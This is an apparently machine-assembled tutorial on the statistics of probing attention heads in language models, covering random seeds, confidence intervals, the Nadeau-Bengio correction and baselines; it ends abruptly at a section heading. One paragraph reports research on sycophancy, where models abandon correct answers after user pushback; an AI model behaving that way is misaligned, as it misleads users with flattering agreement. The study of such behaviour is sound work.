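# Statistics for probing attention heads with random seeds, confidence intervals and Bonferroni correction

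## Probes on attention heads, random seeds and significance tests

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers collect the activations for a set of labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict each example's label from its activations. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, the activations carry information about the label.

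Researchers often train a separate probe on every attention head in a large language model, then rank the heads by probe accuracy. Heads are parallel units within each layer that move information between tokens, which are words and word pieces. A model can have a thousand heads or more, so with only a few hundred labelled examples, some heads will score well by luck. Repeating the work with many random seeds does not by itself solve this problem, and can hide it, because a lucky score that recurs across seeds looks precise.

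### What the probe reads and how it learns

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one long vector of numbers for each token. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it back to them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), attention heads mainly route and combine information across token positions. The other main component of a layer, a small feed-forward network called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), mainly transforms the information at each position.

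A head works as follows. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and turns the results into attention weights that sum to one. Its output is the average of the values under those weights:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ

Another matrix, the output projection, then maps x back to the full width of the token's vector, where the contributions of all the heads in the layer add up. Probes usually read x just before this projection, while each head's output is still separate. In a model with token vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 heads per layer, x typically has 128 numbers. The head produces one x per token, and researchers commonly use the one at the last token, where the head can attend to the whole text.

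The usual probe is logistic regression. Let y be the label of an example, 1 for true and 0 for false. The probe has one weight for each number in x, which together form the vector w, and one further number b, the bias. It computes

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w·x is a weighted sum of the head's output, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as the predicted probability that the statement is true. Training consists of finding the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss over the N training examples:

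L(w, b) = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

This loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the probe gives a false statement a 0.5 probability of being true, that statement adds 0.69 to the sum; at 0.99 it adds 4.6. Most implementations also regularise the probe by adding a penalty such as λ‖w‖², which keeps the weights small. Without regularisation, a probe with 128 weights and a few hundred training examples can easily fit chance patterns in the data.

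For the same reason, accuracy on the training examples is a poor guide. Researchers hold back some of the labelled examples and measure how often p falls on the correct side of 0.5 for those. They rank heads by this held-out accuracy.

### Why every head gets a probe

The practice owes much to *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). They studied the language model LLaMA-7B using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They made 5,918 question-answer pairs from the benchmark, each labelled true or false, and split them at random 4:1 into training and validation sets. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They then shifted the outputs of the top-ranked heads during text generation, in the direction that the probes associated with truth. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow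 instructions, this raised truthfulness on the benchmark from 32.5% to 65.1%.

The ranking thus showed where the model holds some information and identified candidate heads for intervention. Researchers have since ranked heads for other properties. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), for instance, looked for heads that track what a character in a story believes. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, wanted to predict which of a model's answers to mathematics problems were wrong. Their models had thousands of heads, too many to feed into one classifier, so they kept only those that best separated right from wrong answers in the training data.

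Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, probed for sycophancy, which here means a model abandoning a correct answer after the user disagrees. Steering the top-ranked heads cut the rate of such reversals from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma-3 and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama 3.2. Probes on Gemma's MLP layers were also accurate, at up to 97.3%, but steering with them raised the rate slightly, to 43.9%.

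That last result illustrates a general limit of probing. Barez and colleagues point out that an accurate probe shows that information can be decoded from the activations, but that later layers may never use it. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, which researchers then test by intervening on the model. The statistical question comes first, because there is little point in asking how a model uses the information in a head if the head's score was due to chance.

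### What a seed can change

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. The same seed produces the same sequence of random choices, so anyone can repeat a run. Papers often report a result "over three seeds" or "over 100 seeds", and the meaning depends on which choices the seed controls.

In studies that probe attention heads, the seed often controls how the labelled examples are split into training and test sets, so a new seed changes both sets. TruthfulQA has several answers to each question, and randomly splitting the question-answer pairs can put answers to the same question in both sets, which makes the test examples less new than they look. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how models represent correctness, avoids this by keeping all answers to a question in the same cross-validation fold. It uses the same seed for the splits, the folds and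 the random generation of text.

A seed may also set the probe's starting weights and the order of the training examples. In earlier work on fine-tuning, where researchers train an existing language model further, one seed generally controlled both. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) varied the two separately, in every combination, and found that they produced similar amounts of spread in the results.

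Starting weights and data order are probably not the largest sources of variation. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied five deep-learning tasks, varying one source of randomness at a time with 200 seeds for each. Resampling the data produced the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order. They studied full neural networks rather than probes on heads, but here too, someone who varies only the starting weights may leave out most of the uncertainty.

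Some studies vary several sources of randomness together. In a replication with three seeds, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses each seed to set both the data split and the probe's starting weights. This is reasonable for the paper's aim of seeing how much the whole procedure varies, but it does not show how much of the variation comes from each source.

### Why another seed may change nothing

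For logistic regression, the starting weights should not matter at all. The loss is convex, which means that it has the shape of a bowl, without separate valleys in which training could get stuck. With the penalty λ‖w‖² the bowl has exactly one lowest point. To see why, take any direction of change, u for the weights and c for the bias. The curvature of the penalised loss in that direction is

(1/N) Σ p(1 − p)(u·x + c)² + 2λ‖u‖²

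and this is greater than zero unless u and c are both zero. A function that curves upwards in every direction at every point cannot have two separate minima. The penalty also guarantees that a minimum exists when the training data contain both labels. Without it, if a flat boundary separates the true from the false training examples perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow and there are no best weights to find.

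If the split is fixed and the solver (the algorithm that searches for the minimum) runs until it converges, a second seed yields the same probe and the same accuracy, up to rounding. According to the manual page for a widely used Python implementation, scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression*, only three of the solvers use the `random_state` setting, and they use it to shuffle the data. The default solver, lbfgs, ignores it. A researcher who passes 100 different values to the default solver with the same split has run one experiment 100 times, and the standard deviation of zero does not show how good the measurement is.

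Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained text classifiers with 100 seeds each. They describe the effect of the seed on logistic regression as negligible once the training set is fixed, even though they used a solver that shuffles the data. But the transformers they trained on the same kinds of task varied a great deal. In 9 of 11 cases, the standard deviation of the F1 score, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1, was above 0.075.

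The argument holds only if training converges, which not every study ensures. Genadi and colleagues trained their probes with Adam, a gradient-based method that processes the data in small batches, for 16 passes at a very low learning rate, and averaged multiple runs. Training that stops after a fixed number of passes may not reach the minimum, in which case the starting point and the order of the batches can affect even a logistic-regression probe.

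Neural probes, such as small MLPs, vary with the seed because their loss can have many minima and the starting weights influence which one training reaches. This variation can disappear when the seed is fixed. To check its procedure, *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) retrained 864 probes, two thirds of them neural, on the same stored activations and reproduced all 7,776 accuracies exactly.

Small test sets make results across seeds harder to interpret. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) lists probe accuracies for seven language models under three training seeds, with standard deviations from 0.000 to 0.064. One model scored 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625. Every accuracy listed is a multiple of 1/48, which suggests a test set of 48 examples, so the gap between the best and worst of those three scores is seven examples. Another model scored exactly 0.625 under all three seeds, but that agreement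 does not make the estimate precise, because 48 examples are a small sample.

### The seed of the language model

The language model's own training also depends on a random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing that seed means training the model again, which takes far more compute than training another probe. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with new seeds, bringing the total to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Their probes for seven tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, performed consistently across runs. On individual multiple-choice questions, the runs agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

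Those probes read a weighted mixture of all layers, so the results concern the model as a whole and do not show whether a particular head plays the same role in every run. It may not, because before training only random starting weights distinguish head 3 of a layer from head 20, and a role that falls to head 3 in one run could fall to head 20 in the next. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined this for heads that help to resolve ambiguous words, using nine runs of the smallest model. Most models have no such set of runs available, so a claim about a numbered head in one of them applies only to one set of trained weights, even with 100 probe seeds.

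### An example with 1,024 heads

Suppose a hypothetical language model has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all. This number is realistic, since *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) intervenes on each of the 1,024 heads of a real model. A researcher has 400 labelled statements, half true and half false, and uses 100 seeds to draw random splits of 320 training and 80 test statements. On every split, the researcher trains a separate regularised logistic-regression probe for each head, which makes 102,400 probes, and then averages each head's 100 test accuracies. Each statement is in the test set of 20 splits on average, so a head's 100 accuracies are based on 8,000 predictions but only 400 different statements.

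Suppose that the probe for one head, on one split, classifies 50 of the 80 test statements correctly, an accuracy of 62.5%. The head's true accuracy is the share of all statements of the same kind that this probe would classify correctly. The 80 test statements are a sample of these.

A null hypothesis is a statement that a test can reject. For this head, it could be that the true accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Guessing gets 50 or more out of 80 right with a probability of 0.016, so that is the head's p-value. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the head is uninformative.

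A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. For this head, the interval is roughly 52% to 73%, which is wide for a number that a paper might report to one decimal place.

The researcher sets a significance level in advance and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it. The usual level is 0.05, though *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), another probing study, used 0.01. At 0.05, a head in the example passes if it gets at least 48 of the 80 statements right.

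A type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, as when an uninformative head passes the test by chance. This happens a little less than 5% of the time. A type II error is the failure to reject a false null hypothesis, as when an informative head gets only 45 statements right. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a given size. A head with a true accuracy of 60% reaches the threshold of 48 correct answers about 55% of the time, so the test has a power of about 0.55 for that head.

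Anyone who wants to report such a head has three questions to answer: how precise its accuracy is, given that the 100 splits reuse the same 400 statements; whether the accuracy is better than a suitable baseline, which may well be higher than 50% if the probe can use something as simple as the length of a statement; and whether the result holds up after a search through 1,024 heads. If none of the heads carried any information, nearly 50 would still pass the test on a single split, and on average about one would get 54 or more statements right, an accuracy of at least 67.5%. A common response is to make each test stricter. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026), for example, tests the 144 heads of the language model GPT-2 small at a level of 0.05/144, which limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one type I error among all the tests.

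## Confidence intervals for probe accuracy over many seeds

Standard formulas give a confidence interval for a probe's accuracy on a single split. Over 100 splits, the most obvious formula gives far too narrow an interval, because every split reuses the same 400 statements.

### One split

Suppose that in the 1,024-head example, the probe for one head classifies 64 of the 80 test statements correctly, so its observed accuracy p̂ is 80%. If the test statements are independent of each other and played no part in training or choosing the probe, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, like the number of sixes in 80 rolls of a die. The standard error, which is the standard deviation that the estimate would have over many repetitions, is then approximately

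√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/80) = 0.045

The simplest option, the normal interval, extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p̂, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. For this head, the interval is 71.2% to 88.8%.

The normal interval works badly near 0% and 100%. If a probe gets all 80 statements right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. A probe with a true accuracy of 98% gets all 80 right about one time in five (0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.20), and in those cases the interval excludes the true value.

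The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from the possible true accuracy p instead of the observed one. It contains every p for which the observed accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. Solving for the two ends gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. Its lower end is the true accuracy at which a probe would have a 2.5% chance of getting 64 or more right, and its upper end is the accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of getting 64 or fewer right. The interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually slightly wider than one based on the normal approximation.

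| Interval | 64 of 80 correct | 80 of 80 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71.2% to 88.8% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 70.0% to 87.3% | 95.4% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 69.6% to 88.1% | 95.5% to 100% |

The choice of interval hardly matters for 64 of 80, but Wilson is a sensible default for a researcher with 1,024 heads, because it also works for heads with extreme accuracies. Gulati and Wunder use it for the share of wrong answers that their probe catches, since one of their data sets contains only 80 wrong answers. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, also use Wilson intervals because the normal approximation is unreliable for proportions near 0 or 1.

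All three intervals describe one probe trained on one set of 320 statements. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer et al., 2024) distinguishes the risk, which is the error of a specific trained model, from the expected risk, which is the average error of all the models that the same procedure would produce from data sets of the same size. Someone who plans to use the probe as a monitor needs the risk, but the expected risk is closer to what a researcher needs when studying what information a head holds. Repeated splits are one way to estimate the expected risk.

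### Why 100 splits are not 100 measurements

Suppose the head's 100 test accuracies have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation s of 0.045. The usual standard error of the mean is s divided by the square root of the number of measurements, here 0.045/√100 = 0.0045. The 95% interval would then be 0.80 ± 0.009, or 0.791 to 0.809.

This formula requires independent measurements, which is a reasonable assumption in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Jenner, Kapur and colleagues altered the activations for one square of the board and measured how far the network's preference for the best move fell. The average fall was 1.88 ± 0.04 in log odds, where 0.04 is two standard errors of the mean. They averaged over about 22,500 chess puzzles, so each additional measurement added new data.

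A new random split of the same 400 statements adds no new data. Two test sets of 80 share 16 statements on average, and two training sets of 320 share 256. If the 400 statements happen to be easier than most, all 100 accuracies will be too high, and averaging them will not remove the error. With 10,000 seeds, the formula would give an interval of ±0.0009, although the researcher would still have only 400 statements.

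### The Nadeau-Bengio correction

The usual remedy comes from Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, which appeared in a short version in 1999 and in full in 2003. Let σ² be the variance that the accuracy on one split would have if the researcher could collect new sets of 400 statements over and over, and let ρ be the correlation between the accuracies on two splits of the same set. The variance of the mean over J splits is

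Var(mean) = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

More splits shrink only the second term. The first stays at σ²ρ, however many seeds the researcher uses.

The observed variance s² is also too small as an estimate of σ². It reflects how the splits differ from each other, but an error that they all have in common does not affect it. On average it equals σ²(1 − ρ). Substituting this into the equation above gives

Var(mean) = E[s²] × (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ))

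The uncorrected formula keeps only 1/J, which amounts to assuming that ρ is zero.

The difficulty is that ρ is unknown and hard to estimate from a single data set. Nadeau and Bengio therefore make an approximation. They assume that whether a probe classifies a statement correctly depends on the statement and on the size of the training set, but not on which statements the training set contains. Two accuracies are then correlated only because their test sets overlap, and ρ equals n_test/(n_train + n_test), which is 80/400 or 0.2 in the example. The term ρ/(1 − ρ) becomes n_test/n_train, and the corrected variance is

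s² × (1/J + n_test/n_train)

For the head in the example, the corrected standard error is 0.045 × √(1/100 + 80/320) = 0.023. For 100 values, the t distribution with 99 degrees of freedom gives a multiplier of 1.98, so the interval is 0.80 ± 0.046, or 75.4% to 84.6%. This is five times as wide as the uncorrected interval.

A simple case shows why the result is plausible. If the probes always classified the same 320 of the 400 statements correctly and the other 80 incorrectly, whatever the split, their accuracies would still vary because the number of those 80 in the test set would change from split to split. The standard deviation would be about 0.040. With very many splits, the corrected standard error would be 0.040 × √0.25 = 0.020, which matches the binomial standard error for 400 independent statements, √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.020. The s of 0.045 in the example is slightly higher than 0.040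 because probes trained on different sets also classify some statements differently.

If the corrected standard error is right, the uncorrected 95% interval of ±0.009 contains the true value only about 30% of the time. With 1,000 seeds, coverage falls to about 10%.

### The same correction in a t-test

A t-test divides the distance between the mean and the value under the null hypothesis by the standard error. Take a weaker head with a mean accuracy of 0.56 and s = 0.055, and test it against 0.50. Without the correction,

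t = 0.06/(0.055 × √(1/100)) = 10.9

and the p-value is below 10⁻¹⁷. With the correction,

t = 0.06/(0.055 × √(1/100 + 80/320)) = 2.1

and the two-sided p-value is about 0.035. The 95% interval now runs from 50.4% to 61.6%. A researcher who looks at a single head might still call this significant at the 0.05 level, but it is weak evidence, and certainly too weak for one head picked out of 1,024.

For a head with a true accuracy of 50%, the uncorrected test with 100 seeds would reject the null hypothesis about 70% of the time at a nominal level of 5%. Of 1,024 uninformative heads, about 700 would appear significantly different from chance. A stricter significance level would not fully fix this, because running a few thousand more seeds would lower the p-values again.

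### How far to trust the correction

The correction is a heuristic. Nadeau and Bengio describe their value for ρ as a naive surrogate, and point out that the corrected variance is too large if the true correlation is below that value and too small if it is above.

For probes, the interval could be too narrow or too wide. Two training sets in the example share 80% of their statements, so a misleading batch of statements can spoil all the probes in the same way. This raises the true correlation and makes the interval too narrow. But a probe with 128 weights and only 320 training statements may be unstable, making quite different mistakes from one split to the next. This lowers the correlation and makes the interval too wide.

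Nadeau and Bengio tested their method on a letter-recognition data set of 20,000 examples. They drew 500 data sets of 300 examples each and counted how often various tests rejected a true null hypothesis at a nominal level of 10%. The uncorrected test on repeated splits did so at a rate they called "ridiculously high". The corrected test, with training sets nine times the size of the test sets, usually did so at the nominal rate or slightly less often.

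They also proposed an alternative that needs more computation, called the conservative Z. The researcher divides the data at random into two halves, computes the mean accuracy over repeated splits within each half, and takes half the squared difference between the two means. Because the halves have no examples in common, this gives an unbiased estimate of the variance for a smaller data set. That variance should be larger than the variance for the full data set, which makes the method conservative. The researcher repeats the division 5 to 10 times and averages the results. With 10 divisions and 15 splits per half, the 1,024-head example would need another 307,200 probes. That is feasible for logistic regression, and the method would be a reasonable check for the few heads that a paper's conclusions depend on.

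In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) studied confidence intervals from cross-validation, which puts each example in the test set exactly once. They found that the standard intervals can be much too narrow, and in difficult cases miss the true value two to three times as often as they should. For ordinary linear regression, they proved that cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, rather than that of the model at hand. Their remedy, nested cross-validation, repeats the procedure within the training data to estimate the variance better.

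Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 kinds of interval on 19 prediction problems with tabular data. The corrected interval was among the three best, and did best on large data sets, with 25 repetitions. This is encouraging for probes but not conclusive, because none of the problems involved the activations of a language model and 400 statements are not a large data set. No method can be perfect because, as they note, earlier work had shown that no estimator of the variance of ordinary cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution of the data.

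### How many seeds are useful

Repeated splits are still useful. In the example, a single split gives an interval of almost ±9 percentage points because only 80 statements serve as test data. Over many splits, every statement is used for testing, and the corrected interval is about half as wide. Most of that gain comes from the early splits. The table shows the half-width of the 95% interval for s = 0.045, in percentage points.

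| Seeds | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±5.6 | ±8.4 |
| 15 | ±2.5 | ±5.4 |
| 25 | ±1.9 | ±5.0 |
| 100 | ±0.9 | ±4.6 |
| 1,000 | ±0.3 | ±4.4 |

Nadeau and Bengio found in their simulations that using more than 15 splits barely increased the power of the test. In the example, going from 15 to 100 seeds reduces the corrected standard error by 9%, and adding more seeds could reduce it by at most another 2%. So 15 to 25 seeds are enough for most purposes. A researcher with computing time to spare can use 100, provided they don't calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation by √100.

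The researcher needs more statements to get a clearly narrower interval. Halving the width requires about four times as many, or 1,600, and an interval of ±2 points would require nearly 2,000.

### Statements that come in groups

So far the 400 statements have been independent, but the statements in many data sets are not. Suppose the researcher wrote 100 short stories and made four statements about each. If a story is confusing, a probe may well get several of its statements wrong, so the four results carry less information than four results from different stories.

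Let m be the number of statements per story, and r the correlation between the results for two statements about the same story. The variance of the accuracy is then larger than the binomial variance by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

With m = 4 and r = 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so the 400 statements provide about as much information as 210 independent ones. The standard error of an 80% accuracy rises from 0.020 to 0.028. If r were 1, the 400 statements would provide only as much information as 100 independent ones.

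Statements about the same story should also stay on the same side of the split, like the several answers to a TruthfulQA question. Here, that means using 80 stories for training and 20 for testing.

Splitting by story also gives the corrected interval the right width. If the split ignores stories, the standard deviation over splits stays near 0.040 even when r is 0.3, so the corrected standard error is 0.020, which is too small. Assigning whole stories to either the training or the test set raises the standard deviation to about 0.055. The ratio of test to training data is still 0.25, so the corrected standard error becomes 0.055 × √0.25 = 0.028.

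For a single split, the researcher can compute a clustered standard error directly. For each story g, add up the differences between each statement's result (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and the overall accuracy, and call the total D_g. Then

SE = √(Σ D_g²)/n

where n is the number of test statements. Mistakes that occur together make some of these totals large, which raises the standard error. The formula needs a fair number of groups. With 20 test stories, the multiplier should come from a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, which makes it 2.09 instead of 1.96.

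Another option is the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by repeatedly sampling from the existing data with replacement and measuring how much the result varies. If the data are grouped by story, the researcher samples whole stories. It is safest to resample the test results after training, because resampling before the split can put copies of the same story in both the training and test sets.

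Accounting for groups can also make the interval narrower. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) uses data sets built from minimal pairs, in which two examples differ only in the words that decide the label. One pair consists of the true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army and the false statement that he served in the Marine Corps. A probe that cannot tell the two apart will often give both the same label and get exactly one right. The results within a pair are then negatively correlated, and a formula that ignores the pairs makes the interval too wide.

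The same data have other groups, which probably have the opposite effect. Wu and Wei built examples of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, by placing requests inside 261 different wrappers, such as role-play scenarios. The test set has 36,000 examples but provides at most 261 data points for estimating how well the probe would handle a new kind of wrapper. So the right grouping depends on what the result is supposed to generalise to.

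### Combining test-item noise with training noise

Many studies keep one fixed test set and use the seed only for training, for instance to set the starting weights of a neural probe or to choose its training examples. The Nadeau-Bengio formula does not apply to this design, because all the runs have the same test set in common. The variance of the mean accuracy then has two main parts:

Var(mean) ≈ p(1 − p)/n_test + s_run²/J

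The first part comes from the sample of test statements, and s_run is the standard deviation over J training runs evaluated on the same test set. The size of the test set mostly determines which part is larger. For example, take a neural probe with an accuracy of 80% and an s_run of 0.02. With 80 test statements and five runs, the test-item part of the standard error is 0.045 and the training part is 0.009. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.046, so the training part adds almost nothing. With 36,000 independent test examples and three runs, the two parts are 0.002 and 0.012, and the training runs account for almost all of the uncertainty.

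When each seed redraws the split, as in the 1,024-head example, s already includes both kinds of noise, so adding the binomial variance to the corrected variance would count the noise from sampling test items twice.

Gulati and Wunder prefer to report variation over test items separately from variation over random seeds. Their main probe averages the outputs of five small neural networks that differ in their starting weights. To measure variation over test items, they hold this probe fixed and draw 2,000 bootstrap samples of the test answers. For variation over seeds, they report that the individual networks' AUROCs have standard deviations between 0.003 and 0.014. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks correct answers above wrong ones, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. In their view, merging the two kinds of variation into a single ± "would answer neither question".

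That is right for their purpose of assessing a fixed probe that someone might deploy. But a reader who wants to know whether the method would work again needs both, which can matter when the result is close. For one model and data set, their probe scored 0.030 higher than the language model's own judgement of its answers, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.063. If the networks' scores there had a standard deviation of 0.014, the top of the reported range, averaging five of them would leave a training noise of about 0.006. Including that noise would widen the interval just enough to reach zero. It is best to report the two parts separately, as they do, so that readers can combine them. They also acknowledge that measuring the uncertainty of the whole procedure would require repeating all of it, including the choice of heads.

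### Intervals from three seeds

Studies of large models commonly use three seeds. Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe on 20 language models, with six data sets and ten training set sizes, and ran three seeds for each combination. They then fitted curves to the means. Three seeds are defensible here because there were 36,000 test examples and the aim was to find a trend over many models. In classifying statements as true or false, the probe's error fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 0.22 (standard error 0.02). This standard error measures the uncertainty in the trend across seven models, not in the result for any one of them.

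For a single result, three seeds give a very wide 95% confidence interval. A standard deviation estimated from three values is itself uncertain, so the multiplier from the t distribution is 4.3 instead of 1.96. Dividing by √3 gives an interval of ±2.5 standard deviations. The interval narrows to ±1.2 standard deviations with five seeds and ±0.7 with ten.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, report much narrower intervals. They trained a small transformer three times to extract digits from numbers written in different bases, and report a mean accuracy of 99.83% with a 95% interval from 99.50% to 100.00%. The three accuracies were 99.50%, 100.00% and 100.00%, so the interval is the range from the lowest to the highest. The same is true of the other intervals for which they list individual results.

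With three seeds, a 95% percentile bootstrap interval runs from the lowest accuracy to the highest. The chance that all three draws land on the lowest value is 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, and the same is true of the highest value. But the range of three independent runs contains the median of all possible runs only 75% of the time, so it is not a 95% interval.

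The difference between the range and a t interval is large when the runs disagree. In one experiment, Darade and Thorat replaced part of what an attention route carried and measured how often the model still gave its original answer. The three results were 13.58%, 16.59% and 45.18%, and the paper again reports their range as the interval. A t interval would run from below zero to 68%, and its impossible lower end shows how little three runs can establish about the average. For samples this small, listing every result is more informative than any interval. The paper's main conclusions do not depend on the choice of interval. When they replaced all of the route's information about which digit to extract, the share of original answers fell to 0% in all three models.

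### Heads in retrained language models

Darade and Thorat retrained the transformer itself, so their three runs use different language models, whereas 100 probe seeds all use the same one. Probe results can vary across test items, probe runs and language models, and which of these sources of variation the confidence interval must include depends on the claim.

| Claim | What must vary | Sample size that matters |
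|---|---|---|
| This trained probe is right about 80% of the time | Test items | Test statements, or stories |
| Probes trained this way on this head are right about 80% of the time | Test items and training sets | All labelled statements, or stories |
| Language models trained this way have such a head | Test items, training sets and language models | Retrained language models |

Most papers can support only the first two claims, because they study one copy of each language model. With ten retrained copies whose probe accuracies had a standard deviation of 2 points, the confidence interval for mean accuracy would be about ±1.4 points. Extra probe seeds for each copy would reduce only the variation that comes from the probes.

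Individual heads pose a further problem, because the same role can fall to a different head in each copy. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) matched heads by what they attend to. They trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations, with 50 copies of most and five of the largest, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 small. They ran the same prompts through all copies and recorded each head's attention weights. For each head in one copy, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy, then averaged these similarities into a stability score, where 1 means identical patterns.

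Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. When the researchers allowed matches from neighbouring layers, middle-layer heads also had them more often. The dip was larger in deeper models, and longer prompts lowered the scores. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the main update, made the heads considerably more stable.

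These scores are somewhat inflated because each one uses the best match among all the heads in a layer, and some similarity will arise by chance. They also compare attention weights, while a probe is trained on the head's output, which also depends on the value vectors. Two heads could attend to the same tokens and output different information, so the study is indirect evidence about probes.

Even so, it suggests that a head in a middle layer may have no close counterpart in another copy of the model. A claim about a layer is probably safer, because Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, the running vector to which all the heads in a layer add their outputs, was much more stable than the heads. To support a general claim about heads, a researcher should repeat the search in several retrained models and report how many yield a comparable head. The published sets of retrained Pythia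 models make this possible at small sizes.

### What to report

A report should first state whether the seeds changed the data split, the probe's starting weights, the language model, or some combination of these. It should also give the number of labelled statements, the sizes of the training and test sets, and, if the statements are grouped, the number of groups. Readers can then see how much data the result is based on, regardless of the number of runs.

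A bare "± 0.045" could be either the standard deviation over seeds or the half-width of a confidence interval. The standard deviation describes how much the accuracy varies from run to run, and the interval describes how precisely the study estimates the mean. It is best to report both and name the method used for the interval. For the head in the example, this could read: "Mean test accuracy was 80.0% over 100 random splits of 400 independent statements (320 training, 80 test). The standard deviation over splits was 4.5 points. The 95% interval, with the Nadeau-Bengio correction, was 75.4% to 84.6%."

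A report that uses fewer than about ten seeds should also include the result for each seed. Publishing each head's predictions for every statement and split is even better, because other researchers can then compute a different interval or regroup the statements. The interval in the example also assumes that the researcher chose the head and the number of seeds in advance, so it does not apply to the best result from 100 seeds or to a head chosen because it scored higher than the other 1,023.

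## What a head's accuracy is tested against

Every p-value depends on a null hypothesis. Researchers who study language models mainly use four, and a head's accuracy can be statistically significant against one but not another.

| Null hypothesis | What a rejection shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The accuracy is 50%, or the share of the most common label | The probe does better than guessing | What the probe picked up on |
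| The labels are unrelated to the activations | The activations carry some information about the labels | Whether this is the property itself or something that goes with it, such as the length of the statements |
| The probe would do as well if each word had a random label | The probe does more than memorise words | Whether the information comes from the model's training |
| A network with random weights would do as well | Training made the information easier to read from the activations | Whether the model uses the information |

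### Guessing

Guessing has an accuracy of 50% if half the statements are true, but if 60% are true, always answering "true" is right 60% of the time. The null hypothesis should then be an accuracy of 60%. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, probes had to predict how a language model would respond to 100 prompts about conflicting values. The label of interest applied to 42 of the responses, so a probe that always predicted its absence would be right 58% of the time.

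For a single split, the p-value comes from the binomial distribution. *From pronounced to imagined*, a study that decoded speech from brain recordings, calculated a threshold of 58.75%, or 47 correct answers, for 80 items in two classes. The test set in the 1,024-head example is the same size. Guessing gets 47 or more right about 7% of the time, so a classifier has to exceed 47, and the threshold in the example is 48.

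When data are scarce, it is risky to compare an accuracy with 50% without a statistical test. According to *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for brain-imaging researchers, the theoretical chance level applies to infinitely large data sets, and on small ones two-class classifiers can reach 70% even when the labels carry no information.

Even with balanced labels, 50% can be the wrong value to test against. If a head carries no information and its probe is very strongly regularised, the probe may always predict the more common label in its training set. Because the 400 statements include exactly 200 true and 200 false ones, that label is the rarer one in the test set, and the probe's accuracy averages about 46% over many random splits. Testing against 50% would therefore make weak heads harder to detect. A stratified split avoids this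 by keeping the two labels in equal proportion in both the training and test sets.

### Shuffled labels

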